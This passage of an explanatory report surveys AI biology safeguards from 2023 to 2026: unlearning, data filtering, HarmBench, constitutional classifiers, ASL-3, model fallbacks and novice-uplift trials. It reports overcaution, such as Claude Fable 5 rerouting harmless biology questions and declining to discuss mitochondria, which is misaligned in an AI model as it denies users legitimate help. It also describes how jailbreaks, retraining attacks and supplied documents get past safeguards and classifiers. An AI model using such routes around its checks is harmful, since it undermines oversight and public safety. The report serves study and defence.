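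The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing safeguards could withstand, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Of the three approaches, filtering therefore had the best combination of durability and retained general ability.

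There are several reasons for caution. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which by the usual formula gives

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

operations, or about 4,400 times less than the order's general threshold. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn, and experiments on small models can't rule that out. The attackers' 300 million tokens were also only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. Someone with more money and more documents could go further.

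Filtering also failed to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous information in a paper that a user pasted in or that the model found with a search tool. This weakens the claim by Soice and colleagues that a model could not reason with information left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text helped prevent models from using supplied information. None of the defenses they tested, alone or together, stopped an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

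A company that keeps its weights private can at least monitor what users paste in, which makes filtering more useful as one layer among several. If an open-weight model's training data has been filtered, an attacker has to find the right papers and recognize which ones matter, when a little retraining would otherwise have been enough. That would probably be difficult for a novice but not for a virologist, so filtering helps most against the kind of attacker Amodei described to the Senate.

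### Biology in a general test of refusals

A month before WMDP, an overlapping group of researchers published a broader benchmark, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), to measure "robust refusal". It contains 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, including cybercrime, copyright violation, misinformation and harassment. Biological weapons are in the same category as chemical weapons and illegal drugs.

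HarmBench tests whether a model will comply, while WMDP tests what it knows. An attack method, usually automated, generates prompts intended to produce one of the harmful behaviors. The model answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer does what the attacker wanted. The score is

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. Every defense failed against at least one attack, though no attack beat them all. Larger models resisted attacks no better than smaller ones, so developers could not expect scale alone to make refusals robust. They also found that earlier studies had let models write answers of different lengths before judging them, which could change the success rate by up to 30% and made the studies' results hard to compare.

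A model with extensive knowledge of hazardous biology that always refused to discuss it would do well on HarmBench and badly on WMDP. A model could also have a good average on HarmBench while failing on biology, because the average also includes requests for copyrighted lyrics. For a developer mainly worried about pandemics, the average matters much less than the worst result on biology.

Mazeika and colleagues considered marginal risk when they chose the behaviors. They included many requests that come with specific background material, which makes the answers nearly impossible to find with a search engine. But they did not require this of every behavior, because developers may also want to prevent harmful answers that people could find elsewhere.

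Tamirisa and colleagues also tried TAR on refusals, using HarmBench to measure the result. After retraining attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This benefit was much smaller than the one for hazardous biology, and the TAR model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The biology and refusal scores measure different things, but a likely explanation is that TAR had to suppress only a limited body of facts in biology, whereas refusal has to cover every kind of harm.

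HarmBench is still a reference point for general refusals. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standardized benchmark and lists chemical and biological harm alongside cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities.

### How much the order explains

Mazeika and colleagues cited the executive order twice, once as evidence of growing concern about misuse and once to help justify their categories. They combined the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection, and wrote behaviors that would break those policies or the law. In this case, the companies' policies did more than the order to define the problem.

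The papers on open-weight models gave other reasons. Tamirisa and colleagues argued that regulators would find tamper-resistant safeguards useful, and that a developer whose model was easy to alter might be liable for any resulting harm. In August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the order, O'Brien and colleagues opened their paper with warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that new models might soon give novices serious help with weapons, or already could.

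A citation in an introduction is weak evidence of what caused the research, because authors look for the most authoritative statement of a problem they already want to study. Esvelt, a co-author of WMDP, had helped to raise the concern behind the order, which then gave him and his co-authors an official reason to measure the risk. The order probably made such work easier to justify and perhaps to fund, but some of the ideas, including filtering, were older than the order.

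### The advantages and costs of a narrow target

Biology suited this research partly because experts could say roughly what a model should not know. They could write questions, label documents and point to particular papers, which gave engineers specific material to train against. Multiple-choice tests with four options also gave them a clear goal of reducing the model's score to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Two of HarmBench's categories, "harassment" and "general harm", have no comparable set of papers and no equivalent target score.

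The convenience of a shared benchmark made the studies depend heavily on one another. O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords from the WMDP papers and measured the result with WMDP questions, and Tamirisa and colleagues used the same benchmark. If the benchmark's writers overlooked an important kind of hazardous knowledge, all three safeguards could miss it and still score well. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues assembled a subset of the biology questions designed to prevent such shortcuts, and another set without answer options.

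Publishing the questions let anyone check a safeguard, but it also let developers train their models to do badly on those particular questions without removing much other hazardous knowledge. A private test would be harder to game, but outsiders would have to trust whoever held it, as they had to trust Anthropic's unpublished results in 2023. The 122 withheld questions were a compromise, although only people with access to them could repeat the check.

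The overlap between hazardous biology and legitimate science is probably the hardest problem to solve technically. About 18% of the WMDP biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Li and colleagues acknowledged the medical benefits, but judged that giving the general public this knowledge was unlikely to be of much value and might do harm. Removing it would deprive gene therapy scientists, and students hoping to enter the field, of a useful assistant. Li and colleagues proposed giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved researchers use the original, which would require the developer to check who its customers were and what they intended to do.

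## Biology safeguards in deployed models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers tested unlearning and data filtering mostly on small models. Companies that sold access to large chatbots relied more on training their models to refuse harmful requests and on classifiers that monitored conversations. They added these safeguards in stages, beginning before the executive order.

### Claude 2

Anthropic released Claude 2 on July 11, 2023. Two weeks later, in the post about its 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts, Anthropic reported that it had added two biology safeguards to its "public-facing frontier model", which was then Claude 2. The first was a change in training that made the model better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Anthropic cited Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles, as an example. The second was a set of classifiers that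 filtered the conversation, aimed at people trying to collect a series of expert-level answers that fit together.

Anthropic wrote that the training change "meaningfully" reduced harmful answers, but it published no figures. Outsiders could not tell how often the filters worked or how many students they blocked.

These safeguards predate Executive Order 14110 by three months, so the order cannot have caused them, but the federal government was already involved. The post cites Amodei's Senate testimony and the July 21 White House commitments, which it says Anthropic had advocated for and joined. The testing behind the safeguards had begun about six months earlier, before either event. In this case, the company's work influenced the policy at least as much as the reverse.

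### Biology as a trigger for stronger safeguards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about six weeks before the order. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic gave biological weapons as an example of such misuse.

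OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, seven weeks after the order. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas, including CBRN, and OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated "high" with safeguards in place. A model would rate high on CBRN if it enabled someone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

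Both companies thus made uplift the trigger, as the order did in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order required reporting on such models, while the companies promised to strengthen their safeguards or hold the models back. But each company decided for itself whether a model had met the threshold, and could rewrite its own policy. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 text outdated.

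Other developers wrote similar policies. By September 2025, Anthropic could report that every safety framework released by a leading AI laboratory mentioned biological risk.

### How a constitutional classifier works

In January 2025, Anthropic described a more systematic way to build filters like those on Claude 2. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers from a "constitution", which here means a list of rules about what a chatbot may and may not discuss. The method has five steps:

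1. Write the rules in plain language, covering both forbidden and permitted subjects. In the chemical version, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. Have a language model without refusal training write questions on every subject in the list, along with answers to them.
3. Multiply these examples by translating and rewording them, and have a model write new jailbreak attempts in known styles.
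4. Add a large pool of harmless questions.
5. Train two classifiers on the result, one to check what the user writes and one to check what the chatbot writes.

The second classifier works while the chatbot is still answering. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold. Training minimizes

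loss = λ × error in predicting the next token + sum, over all tokens, of the error in predicting whether the full answer is harmful

where λ sets the weight of the first term, which helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

The list of permitted subjects is as important as the list of forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. A developer can also change what the filter covers by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. Anthropic later used this method to narrow its biology filters.

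Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of limited use. Suppose a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all ten is

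0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

The 60% comes from the person who attacked Sharma and colleagues' system most successfully. They called their slightly fuller version of this calculation illustrative, because real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. A persistent attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere, so the true protection is probably smaller.

### What the filters stopped, and what they cost

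The 2025 paper covers two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, a prototype. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with automated evaluations. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a third system that needs less compute.

| System | Subject | Test | Result | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
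| Prototype (2025 paper) | CBRN | More than 3,000 hours of attacks by people | No universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved version (2025 paper) | Chemical weapons | Automated jailbreaks | Success fell from 86% to under 5% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 version | CBRN | More than 1,700 hours of attacks by people | No universal jailbreak | 0.05% flagged |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. The best report matched that model's detail on five questions. This is strong evidence that the filter was hard to beat, but the prototype refused almost half of what people asked, so no one could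 have sold it as a chatbot.

The improved version solved that problem but needed 23.7% more computing. However, it had not undergone the 3,000 hours of attacks. The paper's abstract gives the hours and the 0.38-point increase two sentences apart, so a hurried reader could think both describe the same system. The test of the improved version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to CBRN rules, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, several times the rate for the chemical filter. Covering more subjects seems to mean turning away more harmless users, though the rules may have differed in other ways.

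The 2026 design has a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together, since some answers look harmless without the question. To save money, the design checks each exchange in two stages. The first is a "probe", which multiplies each of the chatbot's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. The chatbot has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier that needs more computation.

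Cunningham and colleagues report that this made the system more than 40 times cheaper than an earlier version, which had itself cost about 50% more than the 2025 type. If the older system still added 23.7% to the cost of running a chatbot, the new one would add about

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

Cost was therefore no longer much of a reason for a large developer to go without such a filter.

No one who attacked the final system got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. All of these figures come from Anthropic's own staff, who chose the questions and how to grade the answers.

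Real attackers presumably account for far less than the 0.05% of conversations that the filter flags. If one conversation in a million came from an attacker and the filter caught it, the filter would also stop about 500 conversations from other users.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic put its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The trigger, by then more specific, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had examined. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold,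 so it treated the model as if it had.

Under ASL-3, safeguards must make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". A company's policy thus made robust refusal a condition of release, which neither the order nor NIST's guidance had done.

Anthropic's reading of the phrase allows for some failures. In its report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic named "highly effective universal jailbreaks" as the most concerning techniques. The safeguards could therefore meet the standard even if someone extracted a single fact, or found a jailbreak that impaired the model too much for it to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of such impairment, with two jailbreaks cutting Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that does less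 damage.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened, and slower, more accurate monitors looked for any the classifiers had missed. The company paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. It planned to respond to each new jailbreak by generating many similar examples and retraining the classifiers within days or weeks.

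These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights, so ASL-3 also covers theft. In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need either a long time or enough bandwidth to be noticed.

Anthropic cited its own scaling policy as the reason for these measures, and Sharma and colleagues cited it as the reason for the research behind the classifiers. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 four months before the release, so the company was not acting under a federal reporting duty, but the argument for the safeguards was still the one officials had heard in 2023.

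### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as the first of its models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the designation as a precaution, much as Anthropic had.

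By then OpenAI had revised its framework to rate a model High if it gave meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. With a moving baseline, each new model might add only a little to the one before it, so a developer could find no significant uplift at any step while the total kept growing. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids that problem, but it does not measure marginal risk in the usual sense, because a would-be attacker in 2025 could already use other chatbots.

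ChatGPT agent's safeguards resembled those on Opus 4. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and checked conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out those about biology, then a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was allowed. OpenAI could also ban accounts, and ran a bounty program for jailbreaks. It based these choices on its own framework, though it named the American and British government institutes among its testing partners.

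Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in the same month but published the model card only in August, along with a risk management framework. The card described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Under the framework, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anthropic and OpenAI had avoided setting a numerical limit.

An outsider with a suitable set of questions could check that number more easily than a phrase like "robust to persistent attempts". But like the 99% refusal rate Altman gave the Senate, it is an average, which is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user. Letting 5% of questions through is also lenient if those are the important ones.

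### Why the protection was narrow

The trigger for ASL-3 covers all CBRN weapons, but the first classifiers on Opus 4 dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic later explained that it had started there because a biological attack could have such severe consequences. Even within biology, the filters left out many possible misuses. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse but wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious".

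One reason was that the experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would add to the danger mostly by helping attackers with long, failure-prone processes over many conversations. On that view, there is little reason to withhold a chemical formula that anyone can look up. Anthropic said it was concerned with help that was "additive to what is already possible without large language models", which is the marginal-risk argument that critics of the 2023 demonstrations had made.

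The other reason was commercial. According to TIME, Anthropic did not want the measures to get in the way of legitimate users, since that would make Claude less useful than its rivals. A company that competes for customers has an incentive to keep the range of forbidden content as narrow as it can. The assumed threat also favored a narrow filter, which could stop a novice who needed step-by-step help without disturbing most biologists.

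### Claude Fable 5 and the broad filter

In June 2026, Anthropic gave up the narrow approach for its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5. It routed most biology and chemistry questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified users when this happened. Anthropic also used these "fallbacks", as it calls them, for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. It reported that fallbacks of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

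Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a few weapons-related questions was enough. It was now concerned about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. As an example, it cited the modified viruses that carry gene therapies, which had also been a problem for the WMDP benchmark. Without special training, Anthropic's newest models outperformed models built for protein research at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic noted that this is the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting, so the result was an early sign of a dangerous ability rather than proof of one.

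The assumed attacker had changed from a novice, the subject of Amodei's warning to the Senate, to a trained scientist. Novices need a long series of explanations and tend to ask for them in recognizable ways. A trained scientist may need only a few answers, and the questions can look exactly like ordinary research. No narrow filter can tell such an attacker's questions from a legitimate researcher's by their wording, so a developer that takes skilled attackers seriously has to restrict help with much of professional biology or find out who is asking.

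The broad filter also affected plainly harmless users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* described a widely mocked case in which Fable declined to discuss mitochondria, a standard school biology topic. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had accepted this so that customers could have the model's other abilities sooner.

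Releasing Fable before better filters were ready was probably reasonable for most customers, who could use it for programming or office work from the first day. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for those filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists bore most of the burden, but they at least got answers from a capable older model instead of the refusals a conventional filter would have produced.

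### The August update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the filter with a version that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask Fable about their symptoms, lab results or biology homework with much less chance of a fallback, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

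Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Fable routed questions about them to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company argued that good and bad purposes are unusually hard to tell apart in these fields. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic component of snake venom.

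The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many fallbacks there had been. In August, Anthropic described it as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. A few weeks later, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of its next model, applied the same percentage to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Under this narrower claim, a working virologist might have noticed no improvement. Anthropic also did not publish how much dangerous content the new classifier missed, saying only that it would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use material. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the update a careful bet, which seems fair, but outsiders could not calculate the risk.

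This time Anthropic cited a government document among its reasons. In its 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence community had warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, and judged that several states probably had active biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic argued that access to the strongest models could speed up such programs. This concern is closer to the one Matheny raised with senators in March 2023 than to the one Amodei raised that July, and it is harder for one company to address with a filter.

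### Access for vetted scientists

A developer can check who is asking when the wording of a question cannot show whether that person is dangerous. Anthropic had done this on a small scale since Opus 4, letting some organizations bypass certain classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules. In September 2026, it introduced a larger scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved scientists could use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards adjusted for professional research.

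Anthropic said it had developed the program "in partnership with the US government". At first only American organizations could use the model, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on extending access to others at home and abroad. Federal officials thus helped decide which scientists could use a company's strongest biological tools, which goes well beyond the reports that Biden's order had asked for. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for the next model, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply. By default, it keeps their conversations for 30 days to check for misuse.

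Vetting also has limits, since scientific credentials do not guarantee good intentions. In the same month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the company had done this voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place.

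Restricted access also puts Anthropic in an awkward position, because it decides which drug researchers may use Mythos 5 and now has drug research of its own. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* describes its new laboratory, its plans for drug programs and its reported purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. In June, when most outside biologists were getting answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold. This does not make the restrictions insincere, since Anthropic loses customers because of them in the field where it sees its biggest opportunity. Its head of life sciences told Reuters that the company was "always balancing" faster medicine against the risks.

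### When a jailbreak had consequences

Several reports in 2026 found that determined users could still get past the safeguards on leading chatbots. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*, the federal government imposed export controls on the Fable and Mythos models within weeks of Fable's release, saying it had found a way to jailbreak their safety measures. Anthropic suspended access to both. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations with the government's approval, and made Fable 5 available again.

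The jailbreak did not necessarily involve biology, and Anthropic had put cybersecurity first in its account of the risks at launch. The government still went much further than it had under the 2023 order. Officials said they had found a failure themselves, and their restrictions took the product off the market, at least temporarily.

Even without a jailbreak, Fable's fallback protects the public only while the model that answers instead is less capable or has good safeguards of its own, and the weaker models are catching up. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1% in a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Opus 5.5, from the line of models that Fable falls back to, scored 82.6% with its safeguards removed.

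## Later trials and misuse cases, 2025 and 2026

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026, AI might supply all the knowledge still missing for a large biological attack unless developers built adequate guardrails. Asking beginners to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers have tested the forecast with exam questions, written plans, problems solved on a computer and harmless laboratory work instead. Laboratory work most resembles a real attack and exam questions least, but researchers have published only one large laboratory trial. Because Amodei's warning concerned models without adequate guardrails, the fairest tests use models with their safeguards off.

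### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has become a standard measure of knowledge. Its 322 questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Test-takers get a question right only if they select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of the best human virologists. The experts answered questions in their own specialties and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

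The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly 75% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.75^5 ≈ 24%

A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score about 59%, so the real gap may only be between good and very good judgment.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had gone from below the expert average to well above it within a year. Amodei was right that models would soon have expert knowledge of the subject, and they had it by the start of his forecast period.

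A high score shows that a model can answer a question that an expert has framed with the relevant details included, but a beginner may not know which details matter. Some of these tests are also becoming less useful for tracking progress. In a related SecureBio test on human pathogens, only one percentage point separated the five leading models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

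Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on the laboratory's own decision, which may not have been the only sensible choice, so the agents may be somewhat more capable than their scores suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, with 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests based on published figures may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary work.

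### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 were closer to the scenario Amodei had described. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans on the key steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than the internet-only group.

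RAND found no clear benefit in 2023, when its teams had seven weeks to write their plans. Anthropic's participants used newer models without safeguards. Either or both of these changes could explain the different result.

The trials are fairly good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but Anthropic was testing its own product. Such studies have also been small, with earlier ones having samples of around 8 to 10 people, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). A plan that satisfies a grader can still fail, and Anthropic called its trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

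### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and Scale AI, ran a larger test of work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices attempted problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no scientific background and answered the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each of these worked under one of the two conditions, usually on a single task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

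Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large improvement.

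On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on the test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most tests the best model did better alone than the novices did with it, which suggests that they sometimes rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

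Participants with access to models did no better on a long virology design task than those with only the internet, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed most of the work a model could have done. If so, the result supports Gopal and colleagues' 2023 argument that chatbots help mainly by finding and assembling scattered information. The result is weak, though, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to answer.

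Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion goes too far, because participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems that a narrow filter was never meant to block. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which had Anthropic's strongest safeguards at the time. The finding is better evidence that models in mid-2025 freely discussed dual-use biology than that they would have helped someone who openly asked for a weapon.

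### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the one large laboratory trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The tasks modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy as a stand-in.

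The researchers randomly gave 77 people the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks:

| | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
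| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core sequence could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) just missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions, and the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. That group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

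So few people finished that the researchers combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility that models reduced success, but the researchers put the chance that models increased it at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

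The trial was too small given how few participants finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Outside forecasters also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% and 27%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's own team, reasonably concludes that there was probably no large effect, but that there were signs of a modest one.

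Whether an effect is large enough to matter depends on how much it changes the number of capable people. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. In the laboratory trial, the model group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the control group's, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore evidence against a 10-point rise from the models of mid-2025, at least on these tasks. But it can't rule out a 7-point rise, which would have doubled the number of people who succeeded.

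The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, when asked about a larger, fivefold benefit in a future trial, the forecasters expected it to go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk differed much less after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

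### How all of these results can be true

Models beat virologists on a written test, novices with models beat novices without them on paper and at a computer, and in the laboratory the difference nearly disappeared. Part of the explanation is what happens to errors. In a written test, a wrong answer costs one question. In a long procedure, it can ruin everything that comes after it. If a novice follows a model's advice at ten decisions and the advice is right 90% of the time, the chance that all of it is right is

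0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The same model would score 90% on a test of those ten decisions. An expert would catch some of the errors, so the errors affect beginners most. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Novices also have to notice that they need help and then ask for it well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one, although much of the work involved judging how something looked. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, those with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without access increasingly believed that a model would have helped them.

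Finally, nine successes among 153 people are too few to distinguish a harmful effect from a substantial benefit. The laboratory result is therefore consistent with the others and contradicts only the assumption that a high score on a written test translates directly into practical ability.

The trial also left out some of the hardest work. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the tasks separately instead of completing one whole project. A novice outside the trial would face more obstacles, but might also have longer than eight weeks.

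### The models of 2026

The most useful later evidence is a reanalysis of the same trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

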